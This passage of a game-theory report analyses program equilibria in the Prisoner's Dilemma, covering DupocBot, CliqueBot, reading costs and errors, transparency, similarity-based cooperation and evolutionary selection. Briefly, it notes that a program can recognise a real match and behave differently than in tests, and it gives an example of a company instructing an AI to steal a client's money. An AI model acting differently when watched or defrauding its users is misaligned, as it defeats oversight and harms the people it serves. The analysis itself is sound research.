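Both calculations assume that DupocBot does not find the two proofs that depend on the open question about proof lengths. If it did, it would earn 1 less against both DBot and EBot, and its sum would fall to 13, the same as TitForTatBot's. The linear procedure would then have no unique starting point, and the logarithmic version would end at a mixture of DupocBot and TitForTatBot. The players would still cooperate, but the theory would no longer select DupocBot alone. The reduction step would also achieve much less, removing only DBot and CupodBot.

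Adding a program can have a larger effect. DupocTrollBot defects only if the other program is exactly DupocBot, so each copy adds 0 to DupocBot's sum and 2 to TitForTatBot's. With one copy the two sums tie at 15, and with a second TitForTatBot starts ahead by 17 to 15.

TitForTatBot cannot be the end point, however, because OBot earns 3 against it. With ten programs in the library, TitForTatBot and OBot have the following payoffs when the other player's current strategy is TitForTatBot.

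- TitForTatBot: 1.7(1 − t) + 2t
- OBot: 1.5(1 − t) + 3t

OBot's payoff catches up at t = 1/6, but the path cannot end at OBot either, because a pair of OBots is not an equilibrium. The linear path then splits. One branch ends with players choosing TitForTatBot with probability 2/3 and DupocBot with probability 1/3, which gives full cooperation. Another ends with DefectBot at 2/3 and OBot at 1/3, which gives full defection. So two copies of one hostile program are enough to prevent the linear procedure from choosing between cooperation and defection.

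By contrast, the path still ends at DupocBot however many versions of CliqueBot the analyst adds. Each version earns 3 against each of CooperateBot and DBot, 2 against its own copy and 0 otherwise, for a sum of 8, while DupocBot's sum stays at 15.

DupocBot can also win under a non-uniform prior. The next table compares DupocBot with its rivals in the original library, where P is the prior probability of a program.

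| Rival | It beats DupocBot at t = 0 if |
|---|---|
| OBot | P(TitForTatBot) > 2P(DupocBot) + 3P(CupodBot) |
| CooperateBot | 2P(OBot) > P(DefectBot) + 4P(DBot) + 4P(EBot) + P(CupodBot) |
| DefectBot | P(CooperateBot) > 2P(TitForTatBot) + 3P(EBot) + 2P(DupocBot) + 3P(CupodBot) |
| EBot | P(CooperateBot) > 3P(TitForTatBot) + P(OBot) + P(EBot) + 3P(DupocBot) + P(CupodBot) |

The table omits TitForTatBot because it can tie with DupocBot but never beat it, and DBot because it never does better than EBot. If the prior satisfies none of the four conditions and every comparison is strict, including the one with TitForTatBot, the path starts and ends at DupocBot.

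### Ties between CliqueBots

The theory does much worse if the library consists of n versions of CliqueBot, where players earn 2 each for matching and 0 otherwise.

1. There are n strict equilibria, one for each version, and all of them are candidates.
2. They tie under both payoff dominance and risk dominance, so none drops out.
3. The theory therefore averages the candidates, which gives each version a probability of 1/n, and traces from there.
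4. Every version earns the same against this prior, so the logarithmic procedure stays at equal mixing until the end.

Two players who mix equally submit the same version with probability 1/n, so each has an expected payoff of

2 × 1/n = 2/n.

Equal mixing over n versions is an equilibrium, because a player who faces it earns 2/n from every version. This payoff is 1 for two versions and 0.2 for ten, no better than the random choice in the first section.

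Harsanyi and Selten required the solution to depend only on the game's mathematical structure. The versions differ only in name, like programs A, B and C in the previous section, so the solution must give them all the same probability.

The result is awkward for a theory that gives priority to payoff dominance. Each of the original n equilibria gives both players 2, so all of them payoff-dominate the equal mixing that the theory selects. The theory never compares it with them on payoffs because equal mixing enters only after the candidates have tied. Mitzkewitz describes the same outcome in the battle of the sexes, a game in which two people want to meet but prefer different places. The theory starts with the two equilibria in which they meet but selects a mixed one in which they often miss each other.

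Equal mixing is also poor advice for a player with even slight evidence about which version the other will submit. If one version seems a little more likely than the rest, the player should submit that version every time.

Adding DupocBot does not help by itself, because in this table it looks like one more version of CliqueBot. The theory gives it a probability of 1/(n + 1), and each player's expected payoff falls to 2/(n + 1).

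The result changes if the library contains one CliqueBot and two wordings of DupocBot. Suppose that players choose each program by mistake with probability 1%. If both players intend to submit DupocBot, choosing the other wording by mistake does not lower their payoffs, and each earns about 1.96. If both intend to submit CliqueBot, choosing either wording of DupocBot by mistake lowers their payoffs, and each earns about 1.92. The DupocBot equilibrium therefore payoff-dominates the CliqueBot equilibrium, and this remains true as mistakes become rarer. The theory selects DupocBot, with a payoff of 2 in the limit.

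With only one wording, the theory recommends mixing DupocBot and CliqueBot equally, for a payoff of 1. An analyst who merged the two wordings before adding the mistakes would also get this result. The difference has a sensible basis, since a program that tolerates rewording is safer when people make mistakes. But this advantage affects the theory's recommendation only if the analyst lists the rewordings.

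### Information that would break the tie

Players can avoid the tie between CliqueBots if they share information that the payoff table leaves out. One version might be the example in the tournament rules, or the one that both companies used last year. The players might also agree to submit the version that comes first alphabetically, which would give them 2 each, provided both know the rule and the list of versions.

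Not everyone accepts the requirement to ignore context. Van Damme contrasts it with theories that allow a game to have several solutions, so that the setting can determine which one the players reach. He considers both views coherent but incompatible. The second is more useful to a player about to submit a program, because a player who knows that the rules contain a sample CliqueBot has no reason to ignore this fact and settle for 2/n.

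### Where a prior over programs could come from

Harsanyi assumed that everyone would calculate the same prior from the basic data of the game. The bicentric prior meets this requirement once there are two equilibria to compare. For a whole library, the obvious choice is a uniform prior, usually defended by the principle of indifference, which treats all programs as equally likely when no information favours one over another. Duclaux and colleagues use a uniform distribution for this reason when measuring how much a signal reveals about an opponent's program. They add that a uniform distribution may be inappropriate if some programs are known to be more common, in which case one could use the programs' frequencies.

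The main objection to a uniform prior is that it depends on how the analyst drew up the list. Suppose the analyst adds five more wordings of TitForTatBot, all with identical behavior, to the eight-program library. Each one adds 3 to OBot's sum and 2 to DupocBot's. OBot then starts ahead by 26 to 25, although the additions give players no new behavior.

Merging duplicates solves this problem but does not help with programs that are almost the same. Two programs that differ only against one obscure opponent count as two entries if the library contains that opponent and as one otherwise. Indifference also leaves open whether to spread the probability evenly over programs or over types of program. If the analyst gave equal weight to programs that ignore their opponent, programs that simulate it and programs that search for proofs, CooperateBot and DefectBot would each have a probability of 1/6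 instead of 1/8.

Observed frequencies avoid this arbitrariness, because players' habits determine the weights. Mitzkewitz's dissertation includes an experiment, run with Reinhard Selten and Gerald Uhlich, that shows what such data could look like. Twenty-four economics students in Bonn played a 20-period game between two competing firms in 1987. They then wrote programs to play it for them and revised the programs over three tournaments.

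The researchers identified 13 characteristics that most of the final programs shared wherever they applied. Typically a program aimed for a division of profits that its author considered fair, rewarding the opponent for moves towards it and punishing moves away from it. It did not try to predict the opponent or maximize anything. The more typical programs also tended to earn more. A prior based on these programs would put most of its weight on a few similar designs.

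The Bonn programs responded to an opponent's past decisions and could not read its code, so their frequencies are weak evidence of how often people would submit DupocBot or CliqueBot. The students also learned from each other's results, and the researchers acknowledged that another group might have developed different habits. A prior based on one tournament may be out of date by the next if the entrants have studied the results.

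Taking the prior from data also means that the game alone no longer determines its solution. Two groups with the same payoff table but different habits could start from different priors, and the tracing procedure could then select different programs for them. This is an advantage with the CliqueBots. If past entrants submitted one version more often than any other, that version is the best reply at t = 0 and at every later stage, and both players earn 2 instead of 2/n.

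## Adding the costs and errors of reading code

The comparisons so far assumed that a program reads its opponent for free and never misreads it. In practice, a proof search uses computing time, a company may have to pay a lawyer to study another company's bylaws, and a program may mistake a disguised defector for a cooperator. Even small costs and errors can change which equilibrium the criteria select. The calculations below are original except where the text names a source.

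### Paying to read

Let c now stand for the reading cost, which is subtracted from a player's payoff if they submit a program that inspects the other program. CooperateBot and DefectBot inspect nothing, so they have no reading cost. If the library contains only CliqueBot and DefectBot, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Player 2: CliqueBot | Player 2: DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: CliqueBot | 2 − c, 2 − c | −c, 0 |
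| Player 1: DefectBot | 0, −c | 0, 0 |

Without the cost, a player loses nothing by submitting CliqueBot against a defector. Adding the cost turns the game into a stag hunt with two strict equilibria for any c between 0 and 2. A player loses 2 − c by leaving the CliqueBot equilibrium and c by leaving the DefectBot equilibrium. CliqueBot therefore risk-dominates DefectBot only if c is below 1, although it payoff-dominates DefectBot up to c = 2.

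Payoff dominance and risk dominance disagree when c is between 1 and 2. At c = 1.2, two CliqueBots earn 0.8 each, so the 1988 theory, which puts payoff dominance first, selects them. The products of the deviation losses are 0.64 for CliqueBot and 1.44 for DefectBot, so a rule based on risk dominance alone selects DefectBot. A player should submit CliqueBot only if the probability that the other player will do so is above c/2, which is 60% here.

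Private uncertainty about the cost of reading supports the risk-dominance answer, at least when reading is expensive. When c exceeds 2, DefectBot is the better choice whatever the other player does. If such costs are possible, van Damme and Carlsson's argument about small private errors extends this choice down to c = 1. The same argument extends CliqueBot up to c = 1 only if costs below zero are also possible, meaning that somebody might pay the players to read. If they are not, the argument selects nothing below c = 1.

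### Why DupocBot loses to CooperateBot

If players can also submit CooperateBot, any positive cost c of reading code removes the equilibrium in which both submit DupocBot. DupocBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so a player who expects to meet DupocBot earns 2 by submitting CooperateBot and 2 − c by submitting DupocBot. The row player's payoffs with three programs are as follows.

| | CooperateBot | DupocBot | DefectBot |
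|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| DupocBot | 2 − c | 2 − c | −c |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The best reply to DupocBot is CooperateBot, the best reply to CooperateBot is DefectBot, and the best reply to DefectBot is DefectBot. If neither player randomizes, mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

For c below 2/3 there is also an equilibrium in which players mix all three programs.

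1. DupocBot does better than CooperateBot only against DefectBot, where it avoids losing 1. Players are indifferent between the two if the probability of meeting DefectBot is exactly c.
2. DupocBot then earns 2(1 − c) − c = 2 − 3c.
3. DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot and nothing otherwise. It matches the other two if the probability of CooperateBot is 2/3 − c.
4. This leaves 1/3 for DupocBot.

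Each player earns 2 − 3c. At c = 0.1 this is 1.7, whereas two players who could bind themselves to DupocBot would earn 1.9 each. Only a third of the players read, so reading accounts for an average of c/3 of the 3c loss, and defection accounts for the other 8c/3. As c falls to zero, the equilibrium approaches the mixture of 2/3 CooperateBot and 1/3 DupocBot from the cost-free table. A second mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses DupocBot with probability c/2 and DefectBot otherwise, gives both players 0.

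The same reasoning applies to the eight-program library, where DupocBot and TitForTatBot supported full cooperation and both cooperate with CooperateBot. If choosing any of the six programs that inspect their opponent reduces a player's payoff by c, no fully cooperative equilibrium remains under the hinge convention, however small c is.

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) found the same pattern when only one player can read. In their example, Alice considers letting a company's AI manage her $100,000. Honest management earns each side $25,000, but the company could instruct the AI to steal the money along with the profit. For $7,000, Alice can have a programmer simulate the AI first. In the cooperative equilibrium, she simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts the company without checking, and the company cheats with probability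 7%. Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company $25,000. Both would gain nothing if she walked away.

The company cheats 7% of the time, so that Alice's expected loss from not simulating, 7% of $100,000, equals the $7,000 cost of simulating. If simulation became cheaper, the company would cheat less often and Alice would simulate just as often as before, because her probability of simulating depends only on what makes the company indifferent between cheating and not cheating. Similarly, in the three-program game, DefectBot's share changes with c while DupocBot's share stays at 1/3.

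Payoff dominance selects the mixture of all three programs over mutual defection, but the full 1988 theory selects mutual defection without comparing the two. The theory draws its candidates only from the smallest sets of programs that contain all their own best replies. Any such set with DupocBot must include CooperateBot, and any with CooperateBot must include DefectBot, so DefectBot by itself is the only candidate.

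Tracing directly from a uniform prior over the three programs gives a different result. At the start, DupocBot has an expected payoff of 4/3 − c and the other two have 1 each, so both players begin with DupocBot if c is below 1/3. CooperateBot's expected payoff equals DupocBot's at t = 1 − 3c. As the players shift towards CooperateBot, DefectBot becomes attractive too. If both players use the same strategy throughout, the path ends at the mixture that gives each player 2 − 3c.

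DupocBot can still earn more than CooperateBot if there is always some chance of meeting a defector. Suppose each player thinks that the other will submit DefectBot with a fixed probability of 10%, and DupocBot otherwise. With c = 0.05, DupocBot earns 1.75 and CooperateBot 1.7. In general, DupocBot earns more if the probability of meeting a defector exceeds c. Harsanyi and Selten's theory also assumes occasional mistakes, but it lets their probability shrink to zero, so the probability eventually falls below any fixed cost of reading code.

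### Programs that defect against CooperateBot

CliqueBot does not have this problem. A player who submits CooperateBot to it earns −1 instead of 2 − c, so two CliqueBots remain a strict equilibrium for any c below 2. Adding CliqueBot to the three-program library also gives the 1988 theory a second candidate, which payoff-dominates mutual defection, and the theory then selects cooperation.

A program can exploit CooperateBot and still be unstable. EBot defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with its own copy, but TitForTatBot and OBot each earn 3 against EBot before costs. PrudentBot is safe from exploitation, but it runs two proof searches. If its proofs fit within the length limit, it cooperates with DupocBot, which runs only one. With a cost of c per search, a player facing PrudentBot earns 2 − c by using DupocBot and 2 − 2c by using PrudentBot, so DupocBot can replace PrudentBot,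 and CooperateBot can then replace DupocBot. A costly program is stable only if it defects against the lower-cost programs that could otherwise replace it.

Costs can also break the tie between DupocBot and CliqueBot. If DupocBot has cost a and CliqueBot has cost b, the deviation losses are 2 + b − a at DupocBot and 2 + a − b at CliqueBot, so the program with the lower cost risk-dominates. That will usually be CliqueBot, because comparing two texts takes far less computation than searching for a proof.

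This advantage is worth little if players cannot agree on a version of CliqueBot. With n equally likely versions, a player earns 2/n − c on average, which is −0.1 when n = 10 and c = 0.3. The 1988 theory first discards DefectBot because every version of CliqueBot payoff-dominates it. The versions are tied, so the theory then applies the tracing procedure, starting from an equal mixture of them. DefectBot is the best reply to that mixture, so the procedure ends at the DefectBot equilibrium that was discarded in the first step.

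### Complexity costs in repeated games

Game theorists encountered the CooperateBot problem in repeated games long before anyone added reading costs to program games. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein 1986), players choose machines to play the game forever, with the same payoffs as here. Each machine has a finite number of internal states. Its current state determines its action, and the opponent's action determines its next state. Players care first about their average payoff and prefer fewer states only to break ties.

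Even this tiny cost undermines familiar ways of sustaining cooperation. A "grim trigger" machine has one state for cooperating and another for defecting forever once the opponent has defected. When two such machines meet, neither enters the second state, so each player can save a state by dropping it. The remaining machine always cooperates, so its opponent gains by defecting. In Rubinstein's solution, where players may replace their machines at any stage, the average payoffs are either 0 each or two positive numbers that add up to 2, so full cooperation, which would give 2 each, is impossible.

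A threat can survive if the states that carry it out have another use. The machine "Tat for Tit" defects in the first round against its own copy and cooperates from then on, so it uses its defecting state at least once. Like CliqueBot, it exploits a machine that always cooperates. *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) analyses a version in which players choose their machines once and for all. Some of its symmetric equilibria have payoffs arbitrarily close to those from full cooperation, and others have payoffs close to those from mutual defection.

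Researchers then disagreed about which of these equilibria would last. Binmore and Samuelson (1991), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, found that only outcomes with the highest total payoff are viable, and that a population of Tat for Tit machines is viable. Volij (2001), in *In defense of DEFECT*, concluded instead that the only evolutionarily stable machine is the one that always defects.

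Volij traces the disagreement to how each approach ranks complexity. Binmore and Samuelson compare machines by their average payoff over all opponents, including rare newcomers, and count states only to break ties. Under the standard definition, which Volij uses, saving a state against the usual opponent matters more than doing well against a rare one. Similarly, DupocBot does better than CooperateBot if the cost of reading code is negligible next to the chance of meeting a defector, and worse if that chance is negligible next to the cost.

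Two later results are closer to the mixed equilibrium above. *Supergames played by finite automata with finite costs of complexity* (Cooper, 1996) gives complexity a positive cost instead of using it only to break ties, and obtains a folk theorem in place of Binmore and Samuelson's single outcome. Volij attributes that change to Cooper's weaker definition of stability, not to the cost. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) proves that if memory is costly and players can randomize over machines, every feasible and individually rational payoff is again an equilibrium payoff. Randomizing likewise keeps DupocBot in an equilibrium, with a payoff of 2 − 3c that approaches 2 as the reading cost c approaches 0.

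Unlike CliqueBot, machines in a repeated game observe only actions, so they can also fail to tell look-alikes from their own copies. Schlag (1993), in *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata*, studied "toothless" look-alikes of Tat for Tit, which behave just like it against each other and against Tat for Tit, but do not retaliate. They can therefore spread until a machine that exploits them appears. CliqueBot would defect at once against a toothless imitation of itself because the imitation's text would be different.

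### Being fooled by a defector

Now suppose that reading is free but unreliable. A reading program always cooperates with its own copy, but with probability e it mistakes DefectBot for a cooperator. When they meet, the reading program earns −e on average and DefectBot earns 3e.

A player who leaves the cooperative equilibrium loses 2 − 3e, and a player who leaves the DefectBot equilibrium loses e. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium up to e = 2/3, but it is risk-dominant only if 2 − 3e > e, or e < 1/2. The errors do not affect payoff dominance, because two reading programs still earn 2 each.

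The ε-grounded Fair Bot is a program of this kind, except that it cooperates with some defectors by design. Keeping ε within Oesterheld's bound of 2/3 guarantees an equilibrium, but the Fair Bot risk-dominates DefectBot only if ε is below 1/2.

For other versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, write R for the payoff from mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting alone and S for cooperating alone. The two conditions are

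equilibrium: e < (R − P)/(T − P), and risk dominance: e < (R − P)/(T − S).

If mutual cooperation had a payoff of 1 instead of 2, the limits would fall from 2/3 and 1/2 to 1/3 and 1/4, so a program accurate enough for one game may be too easy to fool in another.

A program can also make the reverse error and defect against a copy of itself. We write f for the probability of this error and also include the reading cost.

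1. Two reading programs each cooperate with probability 1 − f. By the payoff formula from the first section, each earns 3(1 − f) − (1 − f) − c = 2(1 − f) − c.
2. A player who switches to DefectBot earns 3e, for a deviation loss of 2(1 − f) − c − 3e.
3. A player who switches from DefectBot to the reading program loses e + c.
4. The reading program is risk-dominant if the first loss is larger than the second, which simplifies to

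c + 2e + f < 1.

With c = 0.2, e = 0.3 and f = 0.3, the left side is 1.1, so DefectBot is risk-dominant, although two reading programs would still be in equilibrium and earn 1.2 each. Lowering e to 0.2 makes the reading program risk-dominant, whereas lowering f to 0.2 instead would bring the left side to exactly 1. An undetected defector does more damage than a missed cooperator because it both rewards defection and hurts the program that cooperated with it.

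Choosing at random among n versions of CliqueBot amounts to an error rate of f = 1 − 1/n. CliqueBot then risk-dominates DefectBot only if c is below 1/n, or 0.1 for ten versions.

### Partial transparency

The error rate e summarizes a program's knowledge in one number. Duclaux and colleagues modelled that knowledge directly by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The opponent's actual program determines this belief, which assigns a probability to every program in the library.

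Each of the eight programs works out what it would do against every candidate. It cooperates if the total probability of the candidates it would cooperate with is at least α, the caution level. For example, if DupocBot assigns a 70% probability to its opponent being DupocBot and 30% to its being DefectBot, it cooperates at a caution level of 0.7 but defects at 0.8. DupocBot can now cooperate with a defector by mistake, because what it proves about a candidate may not hold for the actual opponent.

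The beliefs give more weight to programs that resemble the actual one. The behavioural version measures resemblance by counting the opponents against which two programs act differently. The syntactic version counts the edits needed to turn the structure of one program's source code into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program. Transparency is the average share of the uncertainty about the opponent that one random draw from the belief would remove. With eight equally likely programs, the uncertainty is three bits, so a transparency of 0.48 means that one draw removes 1.44 bits on average.

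Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria for transparency levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, at nine levels of caution. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium for each of the six caution levels from 0.5 upwards.

| Caution | Behavioural | Syntactic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
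| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a caution of 0.8 and behavioural beliefs, the change is abrupt. Every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but full cooperation is also an equilibrium outcome from 0.48 upwards. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium throughout, so the selection problem begins at this threshold, and payoff dominance would select full cooperation from there on. If DupocBot did find the proofs that depend on the hinge, cooperative equilibria would also appear in separate ranges of low transparency, so there would be no single threshold.

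The figures depend on the voting rule as well as on the information. In both versions, each program in this library resembles itself more than it resembles any other, so once transparency is above zero, the belief always ranks the actual opponent as most likely. A program that always chose the most likely candidate would therefore identify every opponent correctly. The thresholds apply only to programs that treat the belief as a set of odds.

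Cooperation depends on whether the information reveals a defection. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player could always switch to an indistinguishable program that takes any action they like, equilibria in which players don't randomize produce only the equilibria of the underlying game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. For instance, testing a program on sample opponents offers no protection if the program can recognize the real match and behave differently there.

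### Cooperating with similar programs

Programs can cooperate with much less information than this. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) gave each program only a noisy measure of how different the two programs are. In their simplest example, a program consists of a threshold θ and cooperates if the measure is at most θ. The measure is the distance between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. The payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 4 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone.

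Two programs with a threshold of 1 always cooperate with each other, and this is an equilibrium. A player who lowers their threshold defects more often, but their program also looks less similar, so the other program defects more often too. A program that always cooperates in effect has an extremely high threshold, and looks so different that the other program defects. These programs therefore defect against unconditional cooperators, as CliqueBot does, but they tolerate small differences.

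Every shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also a strict equilibrium, and higher thresholds give more cooperation and higher payoffs. Payoff dominance therefore selects the threshold of 1. Risk dominance comparisons form a cycle, as the row player's payoffs for three of the thresholds show.

| | θ = 1 | θ = 0.6 | θ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| θ = 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| θ = 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

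A player loses 0.4 by moving alone from 1 to 0.6, but 1.2 by moving alone from 0.6 to 1, so 0.6 risk-dominates 1. Similarly, 0.3 risk-dominates 0.6. But 1 risk-dominates 0.3, because a player loses 1.1 by moving alone from 1 to 0.3 and only 0.9 by moving alone from 0.3 to 1. This cycle comes from a natural rule with ordinary noise, unlike the contrived cycle of programs A, B and C in the earlier section.

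The shape of the noise also matters. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also considered noise with a single peak, such as a normal distribution, in a game where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and a player who defects alone gets 3. Equilibrium thresholds cannot lie above the peak in this case, so programs in equilibrium cooperate at most half the time when the noise is normal.

Similarity does help with lopsided outcomes under some measures of difference. If the designer can choose any measure, a folk theorem holds and lopsided equilibria remain possible. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues studied a more natural kind of measure, which treats the players alike, is lowest for exact copies, and reveals little about very different programs. They proved that, with such a measure, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff in games like the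 Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff.

They also trained neural networks on a more complex version of the game, with the two networks taking turns learning to do better against each other. From random starting points, the networks ended up generally defecting in all 26 runs. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff was about −2.8, compared with −1 for full cooperation and −5 for full defection. The game had both kinds of equilibrium, and the starting point largely determined which one the networks reached.

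### What to estimate before relying on risk dominance

1. The four payoffs of the underlying game. The limits on c, e and f above hold only for payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1.
2. The cost of each program in the same units, including cheaper programs that could replace the favourite. If the favourite cooperates with a cheaper one, it may not be an equilibrium at all, and comparing it with DefectBot is then beside the point.
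3. The probability of meeting a defector in any case. DupocBot is worth its cost only if this probability is higher than c.
4. The error rate e against the most deceptive program that an opponent could realistically write. A plain DefectBot is the easiest defector to detect and gives too low a figure.
5. The rate f at which cooperative programs fail to recognize each other, including failures caused by incompatible versions.
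6. What the programs learn about each other, and how much evidence they require before cooperating. A small change in either can add or remove the cooperative equilibrium.
7. The margin of error in c + 2e + f. If the plausible range includes 1, risk dominance does not settle the choice.

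## Checking the choice against population dynamics

The criteria so far describe what players should expect from reasoning alone. We can also imagine a population whose members play the game repeatedly with changing partners. Programs that earn more become more common, and occasionally someone tries a new one. If the population spends nearly all its time at one equilibrium, wherever it started, that equilibrium is a sensible prediction even though nobody reasoned about anybody else. This approach shares few assumptions with Harsanyi and Selten's, so agreement between the two would strengthen the case for a program.

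The worked examples below are original except where the text names a source.

### Counting mutations

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a finite population in which successful strategies spread but players sometimes mutate, switching strategy at random. Peyton Young published a similar model in the same issue of *Econometrica*, in which players know only part of past play and occasionally make mistakes. In both models, a population playing a two-by-two game with two strict equilibria spends almost all its time at the risk-dominant one if mutations or mistakes are rare enough. An equilibrium is called stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not shrink to zero as mutations become ever rarer.

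Suppose eleven hunters play the stag hunt from the first section, where stag is the better choice if more than three quarters of the population hunts stag. For simplicity, a hunter's own choice counts as part of the population. Each period, every hunter makes the best reply to the previous period's choices, except that with probability 1% he does the opposite.

- If everyone hunts stag, three mutations in the same period leave only 8 of the 11 hunting stag, or 73%. Hare is now the better choice, so the population switches. The chance of this in any one period is about 1 in 6,400.
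- If everyone hunts hare, nine hunters have to mutate at once before stag becomes the better choice. The chance of this is about 1 in 19 quadrillion.

The population therefore hunts hare almost all the time. More generally, suppose strategy s is the better choice when more than a share r of the population plays it. The population then leaves s only if more than a share 1 − r mutates, and leaves the other strategy only if more than a share r mutates. In a symmetric game, s is harder to leave if r is below ½, which is also the condition for s to be risk dominant.

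The same count for pairs of programs, again with eleven players, gives the following numbers.

| Pair | Mutations to leave the first | Mutations to leave the second |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot, DefectBot | 11 | 1 |
| CliqueBot, DefectBot, with a reading cost of 0.7 | 8 | 4 |
| CliqueBot, DefectBot, with a reading cost of 1.3 | 4 | 8 |
| CliqueBot, CliqueBot with a comment | 6 | 6 |

At any given time, nearly everyone in the population has the same version of CliqueBot and earns 2. Past accidents determine which version that is, and the population spends half its time at each. This even split resembles the tie that risk dominance produced, but under the tracing procedure each player mixed equally between the versions and earned only 1.

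Two results limit what one can conclude from such counts. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) cites Glenn Ellison's observation that random errors can take an extremely long time to move a population between equilibria. If the eleven hunters start at hare, they have no realistic prospect of reaching stag, even if they would do better there. The paper also cites a theorem by James Bergin and Barton Lipman that the right mutation rates can select any stable state. For example, if hunters experiment with probability 10% when everyone hunts hare but only 0.01% when everyone hunts stag, perhaps because they are content with the stag, then leaving hare is almost 300 times as likely as leaving stag, and the population mostly hunts stag. The risk-dominant equilibrium is selected only if mutations are about equally common in every state.

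### Imitation and innovation

The strategies in these models are plain actions. *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation* (Levine and Pesendorfer, 1999) instead studies a population whose strategies can recognize each other before they act. *Essays on Self-Referential Games* (Block, 2014) describes such strategies as computer programs with two parts. The first part analyses the opponent's program and produces a signal, and the second turns that signal into an action.

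In Levine and Pesendorfer's model, one randomly chosen player reconsiders each period and does one of three things.

- Usually, the player adopts whichever strategy earns the most among those that somebody already uses.
- With a small probability, proportional to ε, the player imitates a random member of the population, however badly that member is doing.
- With a much smaller probability, εⁿ, the player innovates by picking any strategy at all, including ones that nobody uses.

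The exponent n is larger than the number of players, so as ε shrinks, every player changing strategy by blind imitation becomes far more likely than a single player innovating. This is reasonable for software, because copying a file is much easier than writing a new one.

The population almost always uses a single strategy, because imitation alone can make a mixed population uniform, but only an innovation can change a uniform one.

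A strategy s beats another strategy s′ if s earns more than s′ in every population where at least half the players use s and the rest use s′. Levine and Pesendorfer prove that a strategy that beats every other has all the long-run weight, provided the population is large enough. To see why, suppose s beats s′ in a population of M players, where M is even.

1. A switch in either direction starts with one innovation.
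2. Other players then have to imitate the innovator blindly until the new strategy earns at least as much as the old one. After that, it spreads on its own merits.
3. Replacing s with s′ takes at least M/2 blind imitations, and replacing s′ with s takes at most M/2 − 1.
4. Each extra imitation multiplies the probability by something proportional to ε, so as ε shrinks, switches to s become far more likely than switches away from it.

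### How the test differs from half-dominance

Earlier work relied on a stricter test, half-dominance. A strategy is half-dominant if it is a best reply whenever at least half the population uses it, whatever the others do. Ellison showed that a half-dominant strategy is the unique long-run outcome in the standard models with mutations. In a symmetric two-by-two game with two strict equilibria, the half-dominant strategy is the risk-dominant one.

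Levine and Pesendorfer's test is weaker because it applies only to populations with two strategies and requires only that a strategy earn more than its rival, even if some third strategy would earn more than both.

The difference matters for CliqueBot. Suppose a population is split equally between CliqueBot and a helper program that defects against CliqueBot and cooperates with DefectBot. CliqueBot averages 1 in this population (2 against its own copy and 0 against the helper), while DefectBot would average 1.5 (0 against CliqueBot and 3 against the helper). CliqueBot is therefore not half-dominant, although no player would normally have a reason to submit the helper. In Levine and Pesendorfer's model, the helper does too badly against CliqueBot to last until somebody discovers that DefectBot would earn more than CliqueBot.

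### Cooperators that recognize themselves

Levine and Pesendorfer's main result covers games in which players can tell with certainty whether an opponent uses the same strategy. It also requires that no asymmetric outcome be better for both players than the best symmetric one, and that some action guarantee a player at least as much as the opponent gets. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets both requirements, the second because a defector never earns less than the other player.

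The strategy that prevails is CliqueBot, which takes the efficient action against its own copies and punishes everyone else. It punishes with the action that does best for it relative to the opponent, which is defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. CliqueBot always has positive long-run weight. Any other strategy with positive weight must earn the same efficient payoff against its own copy and the same payoff as CliqueBot when the two meet.

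Levine and Pesendorfer also consider strategies that differ only in irrelevant details and so do not recognize each other. All such versions keep positive long-run weight, but at most times every player uses the same one. Occasionally the population moves from one version to another, and players using different versions punish each other during the brief transition. If two versions of CliqueBot each had half the population, the average payoff would be 1 instead of 2.

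As in the mutation models, the population does not settle into the equal mixing of the classical theory, here because players copy whichever version is common. The model still does not favour any version over the others.

### Imperfect recognition

Levine and Pesendorfer also studied noisy signals, in games where each action has a cost for the player and a benefit for the opponent. In this report's Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. Let p be the probability of a particular signal if the two strategies are the same, and q its probability if they differ. The long-run strategy responds to that signal with the action that maximizes

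(p − q) × benefit − (p + q) × cost.

A player therefore cooperates if 3(p − q) > p + q, which simplifies to p > 2q, meaning that the signal is more than twice as likely to come from a copy as from a different program.

This rule is stricter than necessary. In the long run everyone uses the same strategy, so every bad signal is a false alarm. The players still respond as if half the population used a different strategy, because a strategy has to beat its rivals when only half the population uses it.

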